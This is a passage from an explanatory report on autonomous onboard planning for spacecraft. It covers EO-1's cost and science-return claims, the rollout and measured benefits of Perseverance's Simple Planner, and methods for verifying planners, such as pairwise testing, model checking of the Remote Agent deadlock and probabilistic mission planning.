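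Operators also made different kinds of errors once the satellite accepted goals. The onboard planner ignored any goal due to start within 40 minutes, to leave time to resolve conflicts. In December 2004 operators uploaded a last-minute scene too late for one of its supporting activities. The planner accepted the scene, dropped the supporting activity and then had to remove the scene as well. After that, each file of goals carried an upload deadline, and the ground rejected the whole file if it was late.

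JPL points out that the software was not originally intended to run the satellite full time and had not gone through the usual tests for that job. This makes the anomaly count less alarming, but it also means some of the testing happened during regular operations.

### One million dollars a year

EO-1's yearly cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between the 2005 and 2006 financial years, and JPL credits its software with about half of that fall. JPL describes these figures as the cost of the mission in one place and as the ground team's labour costs in another. The mission manager's other estimate started from a lower figure, which suggests that people were not always counting the same costs.

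Sherwood and colleagues give the only breakdown:

| Work | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and command sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Observation planning | $1,140,000 | $720,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 |

EO-1's operations team estimated both columns, using records of past spending where it could. The second column is more reliable, because the mission stayed within that budget from October 2005 to the end of January 2006. The first column estimates the cost of providing the same service without the software, including routinely retargeting the satellite within 24 hours. Goddard's old weekly routine did not offer this, so the first column may be higher than that routine's real cost, and the saving may be somewhat overstated.

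Even if the estimate is right, the onboard planner did not save the whole million, because ASPEN had already taken over steps 5 to 8 of the 15-step table on the ground. The onboard planner's clearest contribution was replacing daily command sequences with files of goals. Ground software could send these automatically, so fewer people had to work at weekends. But a good ground planner could also have generated the command sequences automatically, and nobody published an estimate for EO-1 operated that way.

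### A hundred times more science?

JPL also claimed that the software had increased the satellite's scientific return more than a hundredfold, against a target of ten. The measurement behind this is a ratio of data volumes:

*97,350 megabytes recorded ÷ 837 megabytes sent to Earth ≈ 116*

Sherwood and colleagues define the gain as the increase in science events captured per megabyte of downlink. It was 115-fold for volcanoes, 125-fold for ice and 106-fold for floods, so scientists learned about the same events from less than a hundredth of the data.

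The saving in data could be very valuable on a mission to the outer solar system, where the downlink is slow. EO-1 could send a summary of up to 20 kilobytes at an ordinary contact, so scientists could learn of an event within hours. But the ratio is a fair measure of the benefit only if a summary is as valuable as the full image. A summary may be enough for a scientist who wants to know whether a volcano is active, but it would not be enough for one who wants to study the lava's composition or reuse the image for something else years later.

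JPL's estimate of what this gain was worth is much weaker. JPL valued EO-1's ordinary output at $2.4 million a year, based on eight paid images a day at $1,000 each. It then assumed a tenfold increase, which it called conservative, and arrived at an extra $21.6 million a year. Over five years that comes to $108 million, out of a claimed total benefit of $113 million for the software. But a smaller downlink does not produce more images to sell, and EO-1 was still taking about 100 scenes a week. Only the other $5 million, from lower operating costs, has much evidence behind it.

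A simpler example in the same report gives a more believable gain. Clouds cover more than half of the Earth's middle latitudes at any time, so JPL argues that deleting cloudy images and replacing them would double the number of usable ones. This is plausible where recorder space or downlink time is the limit. But the spacecraft has still used its pass over the cloudy target, and the replacement image may be cloudy too.

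Other missions were quicker to adopt the image analysis than the planner. By 2006 JPL was preparing to use the analysis software on Spirit and Opportunity to find dust devils and clouds, and on the Mars Odyssey orbiter. Sherwood and colleagues explain that the computers on these spacecraft lacked the speed or memory to run the planner.

### VAMOS and Dynamic Targeting

Two later experiments let onboard software make only narrower decisions. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed VAMOS for BIROS, a small fire-detection satellite launched in 2016. The ground still makes the main plan, and it also prepares extra activities that the satellite may add. Onboard software can activate only these prepared activities, for example if the battery has more charge than predicted or if image analysis detects a fire. EO-1 also had follow-up scenes prepared in advance, but it carried a full planner, which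 VAMOS does not require. The VAMOS design suits a small computer, and people can check each option before uplink.

JPL's Dynamic Targeting experiment gave onboard software control of a single decision, whether the view below a satellite would be clear enough for a picture. JPL tested it in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a satellite about the size of a briefcase, built and operated by Open Cosmos. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground ahead, and the software searched the image for clouds. It made its decision by the time the satellite had turned back to point downward. The whole process took less than 90 seconds, with no person involved.

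CogniSAT-6 could avoid taking a cloudy image, whereas EO-1 could only delete one after taking it. The ground team set the purpose of the observation, and the onboard software decided whether to take the picture. A satellite in low orbit covers 500 km in little more than a minute, so a ground team could not have made that decision in time, even with much better planning software.

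## How did the Perseverance rover take over its own schedule?

Perseverance's onboard planner took over the schedule in October 2023, more than two and a half years after landing. Until then, people on Earth fixed the start time of each block of work, as they did for the older Curiosity rover. JPL made the change in small steps. Engineers first let the planner control the rover for about half an hour. When it went into regular use, operators let it change the times of activities but not their order.

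### Idle time on Curiosity

Curiosity's operators divided each sol into blocks, such as science before a drive, the drive and images afterwards. A master command sequence started each block at a set time. Each block ended with a margin, which left the rover idle if the work finished early, and then cleanup commands that stopped anything still running so the next block could begin.

For *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Gaines, Doran and colleagues studied three Curiosity campaigns, 67 sols in all, and interviewed 13 people who operated the rover. They concluded that Curiosity had time and energy to spare. Operators told them that poor predictions of power and duration restricted plans needlessly. On sol 1170, for example, the team dropped the disposal of a rock sample from the plan and cut back weather measurements because the predicted battery charge was too low.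 One suggestion from the interviews was to let the rover add activities by itself when it had resources left over, which Perseverance's planner eventually did.

Late data and difficult terrain probably limited Curiosity more than margins did. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same research, concluded that these two problems mattered most in the three campaigns. On 41% of the mission's sols, the team had to limit the rover's work because the latest data reached Earth too late to plan from. An onboard scheduler can't remove that delay. The study left out drilling for samples, which would become Perseverance's main job.

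### Development from 2016 to 2023

According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), in 2007 engineers proposed putting CASPER, EO-1's planner, on the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and they later evaluated an onboard scheduler for Curiosity. Neither mission adopted one. Perseverance had a stronger reason to use one because it had to collect samples as well as explore, so it had to get more done each sol than Curiosity.

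JPL approved the change in August 2015 and began development in 2016. The project, called Simple Planner, covered the onboard planner and the ground tools for writing its plans. Moffi and colleagues report a forecast that the project would shorten the rover's original mission by about 70 sols. The forecast was never tested, because the rover was already in its extended mission when the planner took over.

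In April 2020, ten months before landing, JPL paused work on the onboard scheduler, probably because it needed the engineers more for the ordinary ground system. The rover could explore without the scheduler but not without commands. Hazelrig and colleagues write that until about six months before landing, nobody had fully worked out what the fixed-time method required of the new ground software. Four months before landing, each attempt to package one set of commands for uplink still took over two hours.

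Work on Simple Planner resumed in May 2022, although *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) dates the start of formal software testing to October 2021. By then the rover was supplying real plans and measurements for the tests. The ground software that already scheduled the rover's sleep and heating used the same algorithms as the onboard planner. Perseverance's scheduling therefore moved to ground software before it moved onboard, whereas EO-1 had mostly skipped the ground-software stage.

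### Three trials on Mars

Between May and July 2023, engineers tried the onboard planner on the rover three times. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes the trials:

1. For about 30 minutes, the planner ran dummy activities that moved no hardware. It started some early and some late, and stopped ones that ran too long. The trial also showed that a plan could be switched off.
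2. Again with dummy activities, it worked around communication windows, put the rover to sleep and woke it up. It also ran heaters while the rover was awake and while it slept.
3. For a whole sol, it ran real engineering and science activities.

All three trials succeeded, but engineers had written the plans well in advance and added them to the ordinary process, so the trials did not show whether the team could produce such plans day after day. JPL tested that in August 2023 by rehearsing on a duplicate rover on Earth, using the results of one practice sol to plan the next.

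On 25 August 2023 the team switched to constraint-based planning, giving each activity permitted times and dependencies instead of a fixed time. The onboard planner needed this information, but the ground tools could also turn it into fixed times, so people could practise writing the new kind of plan for six weeks while the rover ran the old kind. The onboard planner took over on 5 October, sol 934.

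The team had discussed beforehand what would make it return to fixed times. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but several one-sol plans in a row that took more than eight hours would prompt a review. Any strange heating behaviour on the rover would probably have ended the attempt. Chien reports that by September 2025 no fault in the planner had forced a return to fixed times. The team still uses the old method when the rover is in safe mode, during software updates, and when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact, so JPL has had to keep both methods working.

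### The two releases

JPL called the first release SP1 and compared it to an accordion. When an activity took more or less time than expected, SP1 moved the later ones to fit but kept their order. In the earlier example of a drive that ends 20 minutes early, SP1 could have let the rover sleep sooner but could not have added the dust devil movie. SP1 mainly saved energy for later sols.

The second release, SP2, could also add optional activities and change the order of activities within limits set by the operators, so the rover could use saved time and energy on the same sol. JPL tested these new abilities while SP1 was in use, and the last ground tools that operators wanted for the system were ready by May 2024. Waldram writes that SP1's strict rules had kept the rover and its operators from using much of what the planner could do, so lifting those rules became the team's top priority after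 urgent repairs.

Long drives could benefit most from SP2. Most activities have a natural end, but a rover heading for a distant site can keep driving as long as time and energy allow. Under SP2, a drive can start as soon as the earlier work is done and the motors are warm, and it continues until it reaches a cutoff time or the battery charge gets too low.

Most optional activities have been observations of the atmosphere. The ground power model does not count optional activities, so operators can include observations they would otherwise have to leave out for lack of energy. On one sol, a dust devil movie ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing dust devils.

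### What the rover gained

The project has published running totals. Waldram gives those for January 2025, and Chien gives the later ones.

| | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 | To December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Scheduling runs | 6,917 | 10,688 | Not given |
| Activities requested by people | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
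| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

The planner was in charge for more than nine in ten of the about 700 sols between the handover and 25 September 2025. This is good evidence that it works as an everyday system, but weak evidence of a benefit, because the team would have requested many of the same activities under the old method. Chien also points out that the planner was in control when Perseverance drilled the "Sapphire Canyon" sample, which may preserve signs of ancient life. The planner scheduled the drilling of a rock that people had chosen.

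Verma, Maimone and colleagues estimate in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that in its first year, the planner saved about 10% of the energy produced by the rover's nuclear power source by cutting heating and the time the rover spent awake and idle. About half of the saved energy went into extra or faster work. The other half came when the battery was already nearly full, so the planner had to use it up by keeping the computer awake. This wasted more than twice as much energy as the rover used for all its driving that year.

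The rover wasted so much energy because the ground power forecasts were still too cautious. Before uplink, the ground tools check that the predicted battery charge stays above a minimum, which limits how much operators can put in a plan. The lowest charge the rover reached all year was more than 12% above that minimum, enough for almost two more hours of driving. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery above 90%. The planner had removed much of the margin from the activity times, but a large margin remained in the power forecast. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the team was using three power models and had not reconciled them.

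Optional activities recover some of this energy. Chien reports from an informal analysis that 96% of them ran successfully from sol 1319, in early November 2024, to September 2025, and that they added about 7.7% to the other activities. Operators mark an activity as optional when they are not sure the rover will have enough energy for it, so the high success rate suggests that forecasts underestimated the available energy more than it suggests that the planner worked well.

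Chien considers it more valuable that the rover needs fewer sols just to recharge. The best example came within two weeks of the handover. On sols 942 and 947, Perseverance tried to collect a rock core, and fault protection stopped it both times because of position sensor readings. Each time, the planner cancelled the remaining sampling work and its heating and let the rover sleep, which saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The third attempt succeeded in the plan that began on sol 949, which also had room for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that under the old method the rover would have needed a sol to recharge after the first failure and, after the second, three more weekday planning cycles to reach the same point.

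The planner also handles slow heating better. On sol 1250, near the coldest part of the year, part of the robotic arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than the ground models had predicted. Under the old method, the arm would have tried to move at the set time and stopped with a fault, as had happened eight times between sols 142 and 777. The planner instead waited for the arm to warm up. The arm work and a later drive both went ahead, and the team avoided spending two planning cycles on recovery.

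Earlier starts and later cutoffs added nearly 800 metres of driving in the first year, and up to 75 metres to a single drive. The rover drove 13 km in total during the planner's first 16 months. Difficult terrain limited the gain by preventing long autonomous drives for much of the first year. Operators had also hoped the planner would make long weekend drives possible. By late 2024 they had tried this only once, with a plan to drive nearly 800 metres over two sols, but a fault stopped the rover before the autonomous part began.

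### Anomalies and missed targets

From October 2023 to early 2025 the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of them about Simple Planner. Waldram counted broadly, including anything new in the way the team worked, and the team caught most of the problems on the ground. Six reports involved failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to flaws in the heating data that the ground team prepared, one and a half to the onboard software and one to a ground tool. (The halves presumably stand for a shared cause.) In one case the scheduler failed to place an activity. In another, the rover rejected a plan file that arrived by an unusual route.

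The pattern resembles EO-1's, where much of the trouble came from wrong information about the spacecraft. Heating is a particular weakness because a small error can push an activity past its latest allowed start time, which makes the planner drop it. The ground tools now look for heated activities that can move by less than 15 minutes. For each one, they add a placeholder that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and begins heating sooner. This prevents some failures, but it uses more energy and brings back a little of the old margin.

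Simple Planner accounted for about 16% of the reports. JPL has not published a count of the failures caused by fixed times over a similar period, so there is no way to tell from this share whether the new method is less reliable than the old one. None of the 25 anomalies made the team stop using the planner.

The project missed two of its targets. It had intended to start using the system 90 days after landing, but the onboard planner took over after 959 days. It had also intended to cut the daily planning shift to five hours, but by January 2025 the average was 6.5 hours. The 2018 mission plan was based on five-hour shifts from the day of landing.

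Curiosity's mission began with two teams working a total of 16 hours on each plan, but by 2020 one team could do the work in about seven. Perseverance's average of 6.5 hours is only slightly better. Hazelrig and colleagues reported in March 2025 that plans for a single sol took less than six hours, so the shifts may still be getting shorter. Better ground tools could explain much of the improvement, since the length of a shift depends mostly on work done on Earth.

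### No controlled comparison

All of these figures come from JPL employees who built the planner or operate the rover, though they also reported that half of the saved energy was wasted, the least flattering of the figures. Nobody ran the two methods side by side under similar conditions. Verma and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to work out what the rover would have done under the old method, because one extra drive or failed sample changes every later plan.

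Comparing the years before and after the handover would not settle the question either, because three other changes each affected how far the rover drove and how much work the team could plan. In spring 2024, rough ground prevented autonomous driving for two months. In August 2025, the rover received new driving software. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the team that operates its wheels, arm and drill lost 25 people, which Maimone and colleagues put at 53% of the team.

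JPL could have compared fixed-time planning with onboard scheduling by alternating between them from week to week. But the fixed-time weeks would have used more energy, and the team wanted to avoid the mistakes that switching between two ways of working can cause. Without that comparison, individual incidents are the strongest evidence of a benefit. When a heater runs late or a drill stops, engineers know what would have happened next under a fixed-time plan, without having to reconstruct a whole year.

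### Abilities that stayed switched off

JPL originally planned three releases. The third would have let the planner pause an activity while the rover talked to an orbiter and resume it afterwards, made more use of the instruments on the arm, and shortened the planning shift to five hours. JPL dropped it after deciding that the simpler system saved enough to meet the mission's objectives. Moffi and colleagues list a shift of under seven hours among the benefits of SP2, so the project also accepted a longer shift than it had first planned.

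Several other abilities exist in the onboard software but have never been in regular use:

- keeping a plan within a limit on the amount of data
- letting activities in general expand to fill spare time
- aiming for a preferred time within the permitted hours
- combining several conditions in one complex rule about what must happen first

Waldram gives the same general reason for all of them. Each needed testing, new procedures and practice runs, and the expected benefit did not justify the work. The data limit, for example, would have saved too little. Drives didn't need the general ability to expand, because their own command sequences could already stop them at a cutoff time or a low battery charge. Hazelrig and colleagues ranked 16 abilities by how much time, energy and science each would gain. Automatic sleep and heating came first, optional activities seventh and preferred times eighth.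 Planners therefore still can't ask for a time close to noon, as MAPGEN's users had wanted to, even though the software to handle such requests is on Mars.

The rover's hardware also limits the planner. SHERLOC, an arm-mounted instrument that looks for organic compounds, has a narrow range of safe temperatures and does not tolerate very flexible heating. Even so, Chien reports that it now takes better measurements, because the old method often heated it beyond its ideal temperature. The arm that handles samples inside the rover is harder to plan for, because switching its heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which can disturb its force measurements or even damage it. Operators therefore keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, even when the planner would otherwise have put it to sleep.

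## How can a planner be verified if its plans cannot be listed in advance?

Before uplink, a ground team can test the exact command sequence it has written by running it on a testbed, comparing it with the mission's safety rules and asking engineers to read it. The sequence may contain thousands of commands, but it is a single list that the spacecraft will run as written. An onboard planner may produce its plan hours after the last contact, using a battery reading or an image that nobody on Earth has seen. Engineers cannot test that plan beforehand, so they have to verify the software that will make it.

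Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. (Validation means checking that it also does what its users need in real conditions.) Engineers can verify a planner's code, the spacecraft model it uses, and each plan it produces. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that if the model implies every requirement and the code always obeys the model, every plan will be correct. Perfect code can still produce a bad plan if the model is wrong, as EO-1's engineers found while the spacecraft was in orbit. If the list of requirements is incomplete, a plan can also pass every check and still be dangerous.

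Smith and colleagues tested the planner that flew on Deep Space 1. They thought there was almost certainly no general method for proving that a model implies its requirements, so they ran the planner many times and checked the results. After spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in plain English, the testers translated them into formal logic, and a program checked each plan against them. A simpler program recorded whether the planner had finished in time, because a planner can also fail by producing no plan.

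### How many tests would Earth Observing-1 have needed?

Each EO-1 test case covered seven days of operations and had 38 parameters. Of these, 22 described the satellite's state, such as whether an instrument cover was open. The other 16 described the work, such as the number of targets and the length of an image. Suppose each parameter has only two values, one normal and one faulty. The number of combinations is then

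*2³⁸ = 274,877,906,944, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹*

At two hours per test, one computer would need about 63 million years to run them all, and that figure excludes anything that changes during the seven days. JPL had two months for testing and spent two-thirds of it studying results and repeating earlier tests after software changes, which left time for about 2,400 runs.

The team chose five values for each parameter: the normal one, the two ends of the acceptable range, and an extreme value beyond each end. For example, an image normally lasted eight seconds, and four to 12 seconds was acceptable. The team could then vary one parameter at a time, or try every combination of values for every pair of parameters. With 38 parameters there are 38 × 37 ÷ 2 = 703 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values.

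| Test set | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of two values | 2³⁸ | About 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| One parameter varied at a time | 4 × 38 + 1 | 153 |
| A separate test for each combination in each pair | 703 × 25 | 17,575 |
| The same combinations packed into fewer tests | Chosen by software | Under 100 planned |

The number in the last row is so small because every test sets all 38 parameters and so covers one combination for each of the 703 pairs. If the combinations fitted together perfectly, 25 tests would cover all 17,575 combinations. They don't, but software can find a set of tests that comes fairly close. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Smith and colleagues say a few hundred tests can therefore cover the pairs in a system with 80 or more parameters.

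### What the pairs can miss

Some faults appear only when three parameters have particular values together. Three parameters with five values each have 125 combinations, so a set of fewer than 100 tests leaves at least 26 untried for any three such parameters. Remote Agent had a fault of this type, which depended on how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next navigation images were due and how long the probe took to turn toward the first asteroid. The team found it by luck while putting the software together. Nayak and colleagues point out that an equation linking the three times would have shown which values to test, but the program that generated the tests did not take the planner's model into account.

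Pairwise testing also can't correct a wrong range of test values. The Remote Agent testers assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. No combination of the test values would have exposed a problem with longer turns.

Simple tests may still find many of the faults. According to Smith and colleagues, tests that changed one value exposed 104 bugs in the Remote Agent planner, pairwise tests exposed another 25, and other testing exposed 64. These counts favour the simpler tests because the team analysed them first and initially assumed that a failed pairwise test had the same cause as a failed simpler test if the two shared a value. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks, mostly because people had to interpret the results and update the tests whenever the model changed.

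The Remote Agent tests also stayed close to the scenarios that the team expected to fly, so they gave little confidence that the planner could handle other goals. Then the managers' new limits forced the team to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one. Smith and colleagues write that this exposed no new bugs. But Nayak and colleagues, who include Smith and Muscettola, report that the shorter scenario had less spare time between activities, so the planner had to search harder and sometimes ran out of time.

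With little time left, the team looked for the moments at which a new plan would have to change its structure. They found 25 and wrote 88 tests that started planning at, near or between them. The tests exposed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure in case this happened in flight.

Fixing a bug late is risky because the change can invalidate earlier tests. From January 1999, a board of senior project members voted on every proposed change to Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in the software and choose goals that would avoid it.

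JPL added random tests for EO-1, partly because nearly all the systematic tests contained something abnormal and so barely tested an ordinary week. The random tests drew each value from a bell curve centred on the normal value, with about 95% of values inside the acceptable range. For an eight-second image, the standard deviation was two seconds. Other sets of random tests used extreme values more often. Random tests can cover combinations of three or more values that pairwise tests miss, but only by chance.

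The team also changed conditions during tests. The simulator could alter the readings the software received, or change any parameter at a chosen moment to imitate a fault. Tests based on the fault scenarios in the mission's safety document were still in development when JPL described the method.

The reliability of all these tests depended on how closely the testbed matched the satellite. Most tests ran on ordinary workstations, which were fast enough to test the planner's model but used a different operating system, so they could not reproduce the exact timing. The three testbeds with EO-1's type of processor were much slower and had no instruments. In orbit, the instruments received some commands several seconds later than in the tests, a serious delay for an eight-second image. A testbed could also raise a false alarm. During simulated downlinks, EO-1's main computer kept restarting on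 the testbed, which it had never done in orbit. Engineers found that they could cause the restart without the new software, and went ahead with the flight test.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

The error that stopped Remote Agent's first run in May 1999 was in the executive, which ran several tasks that took turns on one processor. Two of these tasks worked in alternation: each did its part, signalled the other and waited for a signal back. A counter recorded how many signals had arrived, so that a task would not overlook one that came while it was busy. The error occurred in this order:

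1. Task A compares the counter with the number it saved earlier. The two match, so no new signal has arrived, and A's next step is to sleep until one does.
2. Before A goes to sleep, the processor switches to task B.
3. B sends its signal and then waits for A to answer.
4. The processor returns to A, which goes to sleep without looking at the counter again.
5. A now waits for a signal that B has already sent, and B waits for an answer that A will never send.

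Programmers call this a deadlock. The remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that the processor must finish before it switches to another task. The programmers had not put the comparison and the start of the sleep in one critical section. If they had, B's signal would have come either before the comparison, and A would have seen the new count, or after A was asleep, and the signal would have woken it.

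The deadlock never occurred in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed, but it occurred in less than a day in flight. It happened only if the processor switched tasks in a tiny gap between two instructions, which depended on what else was running at the time. The testers had varied the goals, the starting state and the faults, but none of their parameters controlled when the processor switched tasks, so more tests of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

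A method that could have caught it already existed. A model checker is a program that explores every state that another program can reach, including every order in which its tasks can take turns. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, report that they applied a model checker called SPIN to part of the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight. They studied the code that stopped tasks from interfering with each other, for example when one task needed the camera on and another tried to switch it off. A task had to lock a condition such as "camera on" before relying on it. The checker examined two rules:

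- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a condition that a task relies on fails, the task eventually stops.

SPIN needs a small model of a program, so the team spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to 500. SPIN then explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, in no more than 20 seconds. The work exposed five errors. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found them.

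One of the five was the same mistake that later stopped Remote Agent in flight. A program checked for new events and then went to sleep, but an event could arrive between the two steps. Havelund and colleagues had suggested putting both steps in a critical section. But the deadlock in flight happened in a different part of the executive, which programmers wrote after the analysis had ended. The analysts' job had been to evaluate the method, and they had no staff to check the rest of the program.

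After the deadlock, the same group tried to find its cause without help from the Remote Agent team. They received the source code on Friday 21 May and gave themselves the weekend. Some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed these to the others on Saturday, without saying where they thought the error was. By Sunday morning the others had written a simplified version in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated it for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

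The weekend exercise was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997. The Remote Agent team had also found the cause within a day using data from the spacecraft. The 1997 result is better evidence for model checking because it exposed the flaw before anything had gone wrong.

A model checker's result applies only to the simplified program it examined. In both analyses, people simplified the program by hand and did not prove that every error in the original would remain. In the weekend version, for instance, the counter returned to zero after every third signal to keep the number of states small, so three signals in quick succession would have looked like none. The errors the checker found were real, but a clean result would not have proved that the flight code was free of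 errors. Havelund and colleagues later used a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "these two counts are equal", and relied on an automated prover to keep the simplified version consistent with the original.

### How JPL tested Perseverance's planner

JPL's engineers combined a mathematical argument about the scheduler with code analysis and tests of individual functions. Reich and Chien explain that testing whole scenarios, as was mostly done for EO-1, would not have been enough. The rover is more complex than EO-1, conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit, and a drive is harder to predict than an image. The schedule can also change at many points. On Mars, the scheduler has run between 5 and 55 times in a single sol.

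The mathematical proof that the scheduler always finishes relies on each part working through a limited amount of input. It rules out an endless run for every possible plan, which testing could not do, but it does not show that a run will be quick enough or that the schedule will be good. The designers aimed for runs of less than 30 seconds, with 60 seconds as the upper estimate. They also limited how often the scheduler can start, so that it can't keep other programs off the processor. Reich and Chien list the proof under informal methods, which suggests that people worked it out by hand, and a programming mistake could still make the code behave differently.

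Software tools searched the planner's code for programming mistakes. A static analyser examined the source code without running it. Other tools monitored the program's memory use during small tests, or recorded which lines of code the tests reached. These methods can expose a fault that would crash the planner, but they cannot show whether a table of heating times matches the rover's motors.

The tests of single functions covered tasks such as switching from one plan to the next, putting the rover to sleep and responding to a fault. Heating needed extra care because it had many special cases. The engineers fed the software false temperature readings to imitate the Martian day or a motor warming up, and altered the heating tables to force particular schedules. In all, the team completed 182 test cases. They did most of the formal testing on workstations that ran the rover's real software with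 simulated hardware, up to eight times faster than real time. They used a duplicate flight computer only when a test required one, and the full duplicate rover for tests of real driving or imaging. Because one case could last several sols, scripts ran whole groups of tests unattended.

The long delay before the planner went into service made it easier to test. Perseverance had already worked on Mars for about 500 sols under fixed-time plans, so JPL could base its tests of complete plans on real ones. The team converted those plans into the new format and used the rover's records of how long activities took, how warm the hardware was and how much charge the battery held. They then dropped a planned programme of random testing, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

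Real plans are probably a better guide to ordinary work on Mars than simulated ones, but they cover only conditions the rover has already met. Five hundred sols is about three-quarters of a Martian year, so the first set could not include every season. People had also written those plans for a rover that could not reorder its activities, so the tests of single functions had to cover the new abilities.

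Testing produced 59 problem reports about the onboard planner, and by February 2025 the team had recorded only six anomalies in flight. These results are encouraging, but neither figure measures how many faults remain. Smith and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2000. They knew of no accepted way to measure how much of a planner's possible behaviour a set of tests covered, and said they could not state objectively how reliable their planner was.

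### Checking each plan on board

Software can also check a plan after the planner produces it, when there is only one plan to consider. EO-1's executive was meant to check the satellite's state before each command, confirm that the satellite had received the command, and check a little later that the command had produced the expected effect.

The team left out several of these checks for time-critical commands because status data reached the executive at varying rates, sometimes too slowly for a full check before the next command was due. JPL acknowledges that, without the checks, the executive sent these commands much as an ordinary stored sequence would have. CASPER's constraints and the satellite's fault protection still applied, but EO-1 had one fewer layer of protection for these commands.

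*Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) proposes a separate program that accepts or rejects a complete command sequence before the satellite runs it. A planner that tries to fit in as many good images as possible is complicated and hard to verify, but a program that only checks the result can be small. Because the check doesn't depend on how the sequence was produced, engineers could replace the planner, even with a neural network, and keep the same checker.

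The checker uses a model in which each device has a few possible states and each command changes the state of one device. Switching on the radio's modulator, for example, takes a fixed time and is allowed only if the amplifier is already on. While the satellite is sending an image, the modulator and the memory output must both stay on. The checker starts from the satellite's current state and simulates the sequence of commands in short steps. If a command arrives when a device can't accept it, or if a rule is broken at any step, the checker rejects the whole sequence.

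A checker of this kind has to be sound, which means that every sequence it accepts is safe. Mussot and colleagues also want theirs to accept as many safe sequences as possible, because a checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless. If the checker rejects a safe sequence, the satellite might miss an observation, but accepting a dangerous one could put the satellite into safe mode, and recovery can take days.

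Soundness depends on the model. The satellite's requirements filled three pages and the model two, and an expert could compare them in a day. Software then translated the model into another language, and translated that into the program that would run on the satellite. Certified tools exist for the second translation, but Mussot and colleagues relied on human review and tests for the first.

The model also assumes that every device carries out every command in exactly the expected time. A stuck switch, or an instrument that responds a few seconds late as EO-1's did, would make the simulation wrong. The checker covers device states and command times but not where the camera points for a particular image, so it would accept a safe sequence that photographed the wrong place. Mussot and colleagues developed it as a case study for a realistic satellite design and did not fly it.

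Perseverance's operators have the more modest concern that a valid plan may leave too little room for delay. If taking an image runs long, it can push a drive past its latest allowed start. Operators can prevent this by giving the image a cutoff time. Chien suggests that ground software could warn them about such weak points before uplink if it had a model of how likely activities are to run long.

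### Plans with a stated probability of safety

When the main uncertainty is outside the spacecraft, a yes-or-no check may not be possible. GRACE-FO is a pair of satellites that have measured the Earth's gravity since 2018. Air resistance slowly lowers their orbit, and it increases when the Sun is active. The operators have a little fuel to raise the orbit again, but nobody knows exactly how active the Sun will be over the next few years. Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations*, look for a plan that keeps the satellites above 300 km with a probability of at least

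*1 − δ*

where δ is the largest risk that the operators will accept. If δ is 0.05, the plan must be safe with a probability of at least 95%.

A Markov decision process lists the possible states of a system, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each new state. Here, each state combines the altitude, the remaining fuel and the time since the last manoeuvre. The model divides the altitudes between 300 and 500 km into 1,500 bands and the fuel into 500 levels, and allows one decision a month. Solving the model produces a policy, which gives an action for every state in every month. Nobody has to list every possible plan, because the calculation covers all the states that a plan could pass through.

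The calculation starts with the last month and works backwards. In a made-up example, satellites at 310 km with one month left have a 96% chance of staying above the limit, and satellites at 315 km are certain to do so. One month earlier, the satellites are at 320 km and the policy is to save fuel. They have a 90% chance of being at 315 km a month later and a 10% chance of being at 310 km. Their chance of staying safe to the end is

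*0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.96 = 0.996*

Repeating this step back to the first month gives the probability for the whole mission.

Rommel and colleagues choose the policy that should give the best measurements, then calculate how safe it is. If it falls short of the required probability of safety, the method as they describe it does not supply a safer policy, even though one may exist. Their published safety formula also uses the safest action available in each state instead of the action the policy chose. Read literally, it gives the highest safety any policy could reach. The reported results do describe the chosen policy, so the formula may be a misprint.

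In simulations of a mission from May 2018 to December 2029, the satellites had a near-zero chance of falling below 300 km and a 95% chance of ending above 425 km. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's average final altitude of 410 km. In the worst simulated case, the satellites fell below 300 km, though that case may be extremely unlikely under the model.

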